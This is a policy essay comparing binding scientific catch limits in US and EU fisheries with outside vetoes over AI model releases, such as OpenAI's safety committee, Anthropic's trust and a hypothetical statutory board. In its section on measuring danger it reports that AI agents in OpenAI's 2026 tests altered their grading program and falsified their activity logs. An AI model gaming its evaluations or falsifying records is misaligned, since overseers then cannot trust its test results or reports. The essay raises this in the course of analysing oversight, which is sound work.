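A lower catch limit costs fishers money this year, while the bigger catches it makes possible may be years away. A fisher repaying a boat loan has a reason to prefer more fish now.

### What the 2006 rule requires

Each council appoints a scientific and statistical committee, whose members can be government scientists, academics or independent experts. Before 2006, a council could hear its scientific and statistical committee's advice and then allow a larger catch. Now it sets a limit in steps:

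1. Scientists estimate the overfishing limit, the largest catch a stock can bear that year without overfishing.
2. The scientific and statistical committee takes off a margin for uncertainty and recommends an "acceptable biological catch".
3. The council sets the annual catch limit at or below that recommendation.

Suppose the overfishing limit is 10,000 tons and the scientific and statistical committee recommends 9,000. The council can set the catch limit at 8,500 tons but not 9,500. The committee therefore has something close to an approval right over higher limits. The law also lets a council take the recommended level from a separate peer review process.

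Congress gave the councils until 2010 to set these limits for stocks subject to overfishing, and until 2011 for most others. It exempted species that live less than a year and stocks that the United States manages under international agreements.

The old system had some legal force too. In 2000 a federal appeals court rejected a summer flounder quota that had at most an 18 percent chance of meeting its conservation target. But somebody had to sue, and the court had to decide how much risk was too much, whereas the 2006 rule gave everyone a number to check a quota against.

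### What happened to the fish

NOAA keeps one list of stocks subject to overfishing and another of overfished stocks. A stock is subject to overfishing if people are catching it too fast to sustain the largest long-term catch, and overfished if its population is already too small. A stock can be on one list without being on the other, because a small population may take decades to recover after overfishing stops.

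The figures for 2017 come from New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018), and those for 2024 from NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*. The Congressional Research Service gives the counts for 2023 and 2025. Grimm (2026), a senior NOAA official, wrote in *Charting the Course on Recreational Fishing Data* that the agency's 2025 report found a record 96 percent of stocks were not subject to overfishing.

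| End of year | Stocks subject to overfishing | Share of stocks with a known status | Overfished stocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | Almost 50 | About 20% | Almost 50 |
| 2017 | 30 | 9% | 35 |
| 2023 | 21 | 6% | 47 |
| 2024 | 23 | 6% | 42 |
| 2025 | 15 | 4% | 42 |

The number of stocks subject to overfishing fell by more than two-thirds, but the number of overfished stocks fell much less and is higher now than in 2017. This is roughly what one would expect from a rule that limits catches but can't repair damaged habitat or cool the water. In a NOAA analysis that Ocean Conservancy cites, 65 percent of the stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or falling populations.

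The figures may slightly understate overfishing. In 2024 NOAA managed 522 stocks or groups of stocks but knew the overfishing status of only 372. For many of these, it had compared the catch with the overfishing limit without fully assessing the stock. If the limit was too high, a stock could pass this test while its numbers fell.

The rule also constrains the councils more than it constrains fishing boats. About 9 percent of stocks exceeded their annual catch limits in 2024. Recreational fishing is especially hard to control, because most anglers don't have individual quotas and managers can only shorten the season or reduce the number of fish each person may keep.

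### How much did the rule contribute?

NOAA counts 52 stocks as rebuilt since 2000, but the rule was not responsible for all of those recoveries. Congress had already strengthened the requirement to rebuild overfished stocks in 1996, and 27 of the 52 had recovered by the end of 2011, when many of the new limits had only just begun. The one stock rebuilt in 2024, Pacific bluefin tuna, is managed internationally and so is exempt from the rule. It recovered a decade early after several countries agreed to catch fewer young fish.

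Some fleets also shrank. In 2003 a buyout retired 91 West Coast trawlers, about a third of the groundfish trawl fleet. Elsewhere, managers gave each fisher a fixed share of the catch, which removes the need to race other boats for it. The 2006 law also set national standards for these programs, so the fixed shares and the binding limits partly overlapped.

Alaska's record is a good reason not to give the legal ceiling too much credit. Its council, which manages pollock, the largest American fishery by volume, had long stayed within its scientists' recommendations before Congress required this. Advice can evidently hold without a veto where the people who receive it are used to following it. Congress in effect imposed Alaska's practice on councils that had been less careful.

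The rule probably still made a difference, since it limits catches directly and overfishing is the problem that improved most. A better test would compare Alaska with the councils that used to exceed their scientific advice, before and after 2006. If overfishing fell much more under those councils, and fleet reductions couldn't explain the gap, that would be fairly strong evidence that the rule worked.

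### How Europe's ministers treat the advice

The EU's main fishing rule is also a yearly catch limit for each stock. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body, recommends a limit. The European Commission consults the industry and environmental groups, negotiates with countries such as Norway that share the stock, and proposes a limit. National fisheries ministers then settle the limits in three days of private talks.

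*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared about 1,500 of these limits with the scientific advice. From 2001 to 2015, ministers set limits 20 percent above the advice on average, which allowed about 470,000 tons of extra fish a year. The excess fell from 33 percent in 2001 to 7 percent in 2015, but ministers still set about seven in ten limits above the advice in 2015, mostly by smaller amounts than before. For example, if they exceed the advice by 10 percent for seven of ten equally large stocks and follow it for the other three, the overall excess is 7 percent.

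The 20 percent is an average weighted by tonnage, so it mostly reflects a few large stocks. Six species, including mackerel, herring and cod, made up about 80 percent of the excess. Carpenter and colleagues counted any limit below the advice as zero excess, so low limits on some stocks did not offset high limits on others.

Spain and Portugal gained most from the talks, with limits 37 percent above the advice. The advice also implied the deepest cuts for them, nearly a quarter from one year to the next. Ministers seem to have resisted the advice most when following it would have hurt most. But part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the scientists' cut is measured from the previous year's limit, and a country whose limits are always too high will always seem to face a large cut. Because the talks are secret, Carpenter and colleagues could only infer which ministers had pushed for higher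 limits.

The EU's 2013 reform of its fisheries law set a deadline for fishing all stocks sustainably, by 2015 where possible and by 2020 at the latest. It did not give scientists a veto over the limits ministers set. For 2016, Ireland's limits were 26 percent above the scientific advice and Spain's were 24 percent above, according to LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016). The Commission counted 36 stocks with sustainable limits that year, the same number as the year before.

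In 2020, the deadline year, the New Economics Foundation's *Landing the blame* reported that ministers were still consistently exceeding the advice. That report is more than six years old, so it is a poor guide to what ministers do now. In January 2024, the EU's Court of Justice upheld some of the 2020 limits for stocks that scientists had advised against catching at all. Ministers had allowed small catches because boats fishing for other species can't avoid catching these fish.

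### Why the comparison is not an experiment

America and Europe differ in more than whether scientific limits are binding, and those other differences may also affect how well the limits hold. The EU shares many stocks with countries outside it, which can leave the talks and set their own limits. When those countries held more than a third of a stock, the EU's limits were 24 percent above the scientific advice, compared with 19 percent for other stocks. American councils manage more of their stocks alone.

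The main figures also measure different things, since the American ones describe what happened to the stocks and the European ones describe what ministers decided. The closest match may be the share of stocks fished sustainably. Around 2015, this was 52 percent of assessed stocks in the Northeast Atlantic, while about 90 percent of American stocks with a known status were not subject to overfishing. That gap is large, but the two regions differed in history, fleets and data as well as in law.

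### Where the pressure goes

A council that wants a higher limit has to get a higher number from the scientists, find an exemption or persuade Congress to change the law.

Disputes over the science are the most obvious result. In 2011 a new assessment found Gulf of Maine cod in far worse condition than scientists had thought three years earlier. NOAA used temporary powers to let some overfishing continue in 2012, then cut the limit by 77 percent in 2013. Many fishers understandably stopped trusting the assessments. In the Gulf of Mexico, where anglers insisted that red snapper were plentiful, Congress paid for an independent count. It found roughly three times as many fish as the official estimate, but many lived away from the reefs where people usually fish. The scientific and statistical committee initially recommended only a slightly larger catch.

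The uncertainty margin is a less visible place to push. Several councils use a formula like this one:

acceptable biological catch = *L* × *e*^(*σz*)

Here *L* is the best estimate of the overfishing limit and *σ* measures how uncertain it is. The value of *z* depends on the chance of overfishing that the council will accept, which federal guidelines cap at 50 percent. At 50 percent, *z* is zero and there is no margin. At 45 percent *z* is −0.126, and at 40 percent it is −0.253.

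If *L* is 10,000 tons and *σ* is 0.5, accepting a 40 percent risk gives a catch of about 8,810 tons. Accepting 45 percent gives about 9,390, which adds about 580 tons without any scientist changing an estimate. This is partly appropriate, because how much risk to take is not a purely scientific question. But it means a council can loosen a binding limit by changing its policy on risk.

Poor data can have the opposite effect. If *σ* doubles to 1, the catch at a 45 percent risk falls to about 8,820 tons. NOAA's fisheries service has lost nearly 550 of its roughly 3,000 employees since early 2025, according to Ocean Conservancy, and these cuts could lead to lower limits for fishers. Scientists could also miss a decline altogether. In the Gulf of Alaska, where surveys took place only every other year, they were slow to notice that Pacific cod were disappearing, and the fishery closed. The public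 gets information late as well. NOAA had not released its legally required report for 2024 by October 2025, according to Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025), but it has since done so.

Councils also choose the members of the scientific and statistical committee. Members serve for several years and must disclose their financial interests, which gives them some protection, but a council that dislikes their advice can look for more agreeable replacements when their terms end.

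Managers can also leave the scientists' limit unchanged but exempt some fish from it. On the West Coast, managers are removing 35 groundfish stocks from federal management and moving another 18 into a category with few or no safeguards. NOAA says it lacks the time and money to manage every stock, which may be true, but many states have even less capacity. Ocean Conservancy also warns that special permits under consideration for red snapper in the South Atlantic could let anglers catch far more than the limit.

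The Trump administration has pushed for larger catches since 2025. NOAA Fisheries' *Administration Commercial Fishing Industry Wins* lists an emergency rule that raised the 2026 catch limits for three West Coast species by 9 to 11 percent. The rule also raised the overfishing limits and acceptable biological catches, so the new catch limits did not have to exceed them. NOAA's list does not show whether the scientists had asked for these changes. New data can justify a higher limit, and a limit that is too low takes work away from people without benefiting the fish.

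In September 2026 President Trump signed the order *Restoring American Saltwater Angling and Recreation*, and NOAA is now working on recreational fishing data as part of carrying it out. Better data would help everyone, but managers use estimates of anglers' catch to decide when a season must end, so a change in how NOAA estimates that catch could lengthen a season even if the limit stayed the same.

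Efforts to change the law itself have had less success. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give councils more flexibility over catch limits, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar bill and a rival one with stronger conservation rules both failed in the 2021–2022 Congress.

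## Do the lessons of co-management apply to AI companies?

The main legal lesson of co-management, that a veto needs a basis the company cannot change on its own, applies well to AI developers. The lesson about patience applies poorly because a developer that holds back a model may see a rival release a similar one within weeks, whereas the Mirarr could refuse a uranium mine for decades and the land stayed as it was.

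### The case for the comparison

A uranium mine, a herring fishery and a new AI model can all earn a lot of money while exposing other people to harm. In each case, somebody outside the business has the job of refusing on those people's behalf. The refusal can fail for the same reasons: information arrives too late, people don't accept the refusal, or overriding it has few consequences for the company.

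Co-management also provides evidence that is not yet available from AI vetoes, which are too new. The Mirarr's veto held after the price of uranium had risen more than tenfold, and no AI veto has publicly faced a comparable rise in the financial incentive to override it.

Research on other industries points to similar conditions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, with consequences for failing to do so. The paper collects fifty older ways of saying no, including juries, quarantine and football referees, and finds that almost all began as a single rule. Fifty hand-picked examples can't show how often such rules work, and three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the answer.

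Comparisons can also mislead. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) warn in *The Digital Gorilla* of an "analogy trap", in which governments treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure and end up with rules that contradict each other. Treating AI as a fishery could lead to the same problem.

### What scholars have taken from Ostrom

No published study appears to compare the record of co-management vetoes with vetoes over AI releases. Scholars who apply Ostrom's principles to AI mostly write about sharing resources, and those who write about vetoes mostly take their examples from other fields.

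*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to apply Ostrom's eight principles to AI. It covers data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy that communities hold in common, and rates how well existing projects follow each principle. Graduated penalties are among the principles they follow least well. For example, hospitals can train a model together without pooling their patients' records, but if one hospital sends in corrupted results, the others can only expel it. The ratings are Garrido-Merchán's own judgments, and the paper is about building shared AI, not stopping a company's model.

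*Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) comes closer to the problem of dangerous releases. It separates shared resources that people use up, such as fish, from shared harms that people add to, such as pollution. It then examines whether Ostrom's principles also work for shared harms, using the Linux kernel and electronic waste as cases. AI risk looks more like pollution than a fish stock, because a developer gets the revenue from a risky release but shares the danger with everyone else. The principles might then help developers restrain each other, which is a different task from making one developer accept an outsider's veto.

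Other work is more theoretical. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) puts the principles into a mathematical model of evolving groups, where they curb destructive competition inside a group. *Reformatting Ostrom Design Principles to Make Corporations a Common Pool Resource* (Turnbull, 2026) proposes using them to redesign companies in general, so that shareholders no longer compete with everyone else for the benefits. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) says that England's common lands "were stolen" rather than ruined by overuse, a warning that good rules among users are little protection against a stronger party that wants the resource.

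Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, do propose binding vetoes, over military uses of AI research. Their precedents are nuclear inspections, the boards that review medical research, and export controls. They argue that responsibility fades as more people share a decision, and express this as

enforceable share = *α*^(*n*−1) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of people or bodies involved and *α* is the chance that each additional one cooperates. With six of them and a 95 percent chance each, the share is 0.95⁵/6, or about 13 percent. A veto raises it to 100 percent, but only because the model assumes so. Unilever's dispute with the Ben & Jerry's directors is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

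Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to connecting resource co-management with outside vetoes over AI. They cite Ostrom in support of having several independent centers of control over AI. They also want an outside supervisor with the power to halt a training run or a release, but they model that supervisor on banking.

### Who granted the right?

The lessons of co-management are weaker for AI companies because the companies set up their own checks. Washington's tribes have a treaty right and Aboriginal owners in the Northern Territory have rights under an Act of Parliament, but Anthropic designed its own trust, and OpenAI set up its committee before any attorney general insisted on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a laboratory that stands to lose years of work can withdraw from it, restructure, or move the work elsewhere.

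The best reply is that the Mirarr's veto also came from a contract. ERA could not cancel that contract alone, just as OpenAI cannot cancel its agreement with California alone. The Mirarr could also bargain by refusing to let ERA use the existing mill.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could bargain in the same way, by making outside supervision a condition of doing business with a developer. A cloud provider has roughly the same leverage over a model as the land council had over the mill. But Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so they have much less reason to insist on conditions than the Mirarr had.

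### Who lives with the results?

The Haida eat the herring eggs they gather, and the Mirarr have sacred sites near the uranium. By contrast, OpenAI's committee members and Anthropic's trustees face no more danger from AI than anyone else, and the public did not choose them. This weakens their claim to speak for the people at risk. They may also be less determined, since none of them would lose a home or a livelihood by giving way.

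Sahoo and colleagues would give the veto to the people most exposed. On a body that governs surveillance systems, for instance, representatives of the people under surveillance would have as much power as the technical experts. This could work where a system threatens a particular group. It is harder to apply to a model that might help someone attack any hospital or power grid, because almost everyone is exposed.

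However, people who live with the results of a decision are not always cautious. Fishers on the American councils depend on the stocks they manage, yet Congress had to stop councils from exceeding their scientists' advice. A trustee with no money at stake may find it easier to refuse than a fisher with a loan to repay. But Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that because many directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

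### Will the model wait?

The uranium at Jabiluka is still there, and a later generation of Mirarr could decide to sell it. An AI model, however, loses much of its value within months, and a rival may release something similar in the meantime. This reverses the lesson about patience from the mining cases, where time mostly helped the people who refused. In AI, each week makes a refusal more expensive and less useful.

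The aims also differ. The Mirarr wanted to protect one place, so it didn't matter to them if a mine in Canada sold the uranium instead. A safety committee wants to prevent a harm that another company's model could cause just as easily.

Suppose that if one developer is blocked from releasing a dangerous model, there is a 70 percent chance that a rival will soon release one that would do the same harm. Blocking that developer then prevents only 30 percent of the expected harm. If a veto covered every major developer and cut the chance of a similar release to 20 percent, it would prevent 80 percent. A fishery's catch limit has this advantage because it applies to all the boats.

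Even a short delay can help, because it gives hospitals and software companies time to fix weaknesses that a model could exploit. Developers could also agree to wait together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists joint pauses at certain safety thresholds as one way developers could cooperate. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes that developers tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular warning signs. Developers fear that such cooperation would break antitrust law, but Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that policymakers already have the tools to fix this.

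In its charter, OpenAI makes the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the promise still stands and explain how the company would keep it.

### Can anyone measure the danger?

American catch limits depend on a number from scientists, and nobody can yet put a comparable number on an AI model's danger. A model may also interfere with its own tests, which fish don't do in a survey. During OpenAI's tests in July 2026, agents altered the program that was grading them and falsified their own activity logs, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. These differences weaken the case for copying catch limits directly.

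But fish counts can be badly wrong too, as the disputes over cod and red snapper showed. The American system lowers the allowed catch when scientists are less certain. AI developers could likewise place tighter restrictions on a model whose test results are hard to trust.

The Mirarr may refuse for their own reasons, so their veto requires no measurements. An AI board with the same freedom could act on a well-founded suspicion, but it could also block a safe model out of prejudice or excessive caution. Because the public did not choose the board's members, people would be less willing to accept such a decision from them than from the Mirarr, who own the land.

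### Can the developer take it back?

The lesson about early refusal still applies to AI companies and becomes more urgent, because nobody can recall published weights. Mining can also do irreversible harm, as when Fortescue destroyed cultural sites.

The strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic run on servers that the companies control, so stopping one after release can still limit further harm. A body with limited time and staff should therefore look first at open-weight releases, which can't be recalled.

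### Is there time to decide?

The dispute over the Jabiluka lease was still in court almost two years after the Northern Territory refused to renew it. An AI developer may decide on a release in a few weeks. The lesson that courts protect vetoes therefore applies less well to AI releases, unless a judge can act before the release.

The problem can also begin inside the company. OpenAI's staff took until July 2026 to understand what they had first seen in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a new model arrives every 60 days and each review takes 90, a single team falls 30 days further behind with each model. Comparing the two times would only provide a warning sign, because a long review can still miss the main danger.

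A rule like the Northern Territory's, under which undecided applications lapse, could partly solve the problem. An AI developer could not release a model until the outside body agreed, so a slow review would delay the release instead of exposing the public to a model still under review. But the body could also block a model by doing nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal.

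### Five conditions for a veto that can last

The resource cases suggest five conditions that help a veto survive pressure. The statutory board in the table is a body Congress could create, modeled on bank supervision. It does not exist, so its column shows what a good law could provide.

| Condition | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Statutory board |
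| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent legal basis | Partly met: an agreement with California supports the veto | Partly met: the charter covers directors, but only company policy covers some releases | Met |
| Early information | Partly met for releases; unknown for incidents | Partly met: trustees can ask, but have no right to notice of releases | Met if examiners work inside the company |
| Own staff and money | Unknown: the Foundation can demand both | Unknown: trustees can request both | Met if a levy on developers pays for them |
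| Access to a court | Partly met: the attorney general can sue; unknown whether the committee can | Partly met: trustees can enforce the trust agreement, which gives them no general veto | Met |
| Protection from removal | Weak: the Foundation's board can presumably replace members | Partly met: trustees elect each other, but founders and employees may be able to change the trust | Weak: the president could probably dismiss members |

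The committee's position in court is less secure than it looks. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the contract that creates the approval right is between the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company. If the company broke the contract, the Foundation's board would probably decide whether to sue, and most of its members also sit on the company's board.

The Mirarr do well on nearly all of these conditions. Nobody can remove them as traditional owners, and AI bodies will find this protection the hardest to copy.

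A body can meet all five conditions and still not act. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and expressed concerns about it for years. The regulator used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

### One disputed release, three arrangements

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on day 20. On day 0, its testers find a way to bypass the safeguards, which would let users attack hospital computer systems. A full fix will take until day 60. Management thinks the existing safeguards are good enough and expects a rival to release a similar model on day 30. Waiting for the fix would cost the developer $2 billion.

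At OpenAI, the dispute might go like this:

1. Company leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on day 5. If they leave out the test result, the committee may never learn of it.
2. The committee asks for more tests before its final review. Such requests have delayed models before.
3. On day 15 it votes. If all five members attend, three must oppose the release to block it. Management argues that holding back would leave the market to a more dangerous rival. Members may consider this argument because it concerns OpenAI's mission, but they may not consider the $2 billion.
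4. If three members refuse and management obeys, the model comes out on day 60. Staff may go on using it internally in the meantime.
5. If management releases it anyway, the Foundation can replace the company's directors, and the attorney general can go to court if somebody reports the breach.

The committee has a real chance of stopping this release, but its attempt is most likely to fail at the vote on day 15, when at least one member who also sits on the company's board would have to vote against the company's plan.

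At Anthropic, the trustees would probably be too late, even with all seven board seats filled:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide that the safeguards are adequate. The board's safety and risk committee can question them.
2. The rival's model is not out yet, so management bases its case on its own safeguards. The trust therefore has no right to approve the Risk Report.
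3. A worried director tells the trustees on day 10. They can replace three directors at once, but they need a fourth vote to control the board.
4. If the director in the designated seat supports the release, the trustees can try to replace them. The nominating committee can send that decision to the employees, many of whom own shares that could fall if the model is late.
5. The model comes out on day 20, before the employees have voted. A new board majority could still withdraw it later.

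Employees would be voting at a difficult time, because Anthropic is likely to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). If management instead waited until day 30 and justified the release mainly by pointing to the rival's model, the trustees could refuse to approve it. But their veto would do the least good then, because the rival's model would already be available.

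Now suppose Congress had created a statutory board and given it the deadlines that the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary:

1. An examiner inside the company sees the test result on day 0 and must alert the board by day 3 if the danger looks imminent and catastrophic.
2. The board asks whether the model could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Attacks on hospitals might, but the developer replies that its testers only got round a safeguard and harmed nobody.
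3. If the board orders a halt on day 4, the provisional order expires on day 49, which is 11 days before the fix is ready. To cover the gap, the board must make a written finding and issue a final order.
4. The developer asks for a fast hearing and then goes to federal court. The board has to defend its evidence in both places.
5. Examiners at the rival company look for the same flaw before day 30. If they find it, the board can stop that model too.

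The board covers both companies, so its order need not give the rival the market, unless the rival is abroad and outside the board's authority. But if the president wants the model released, the board's members could lose their jobs before day 49.
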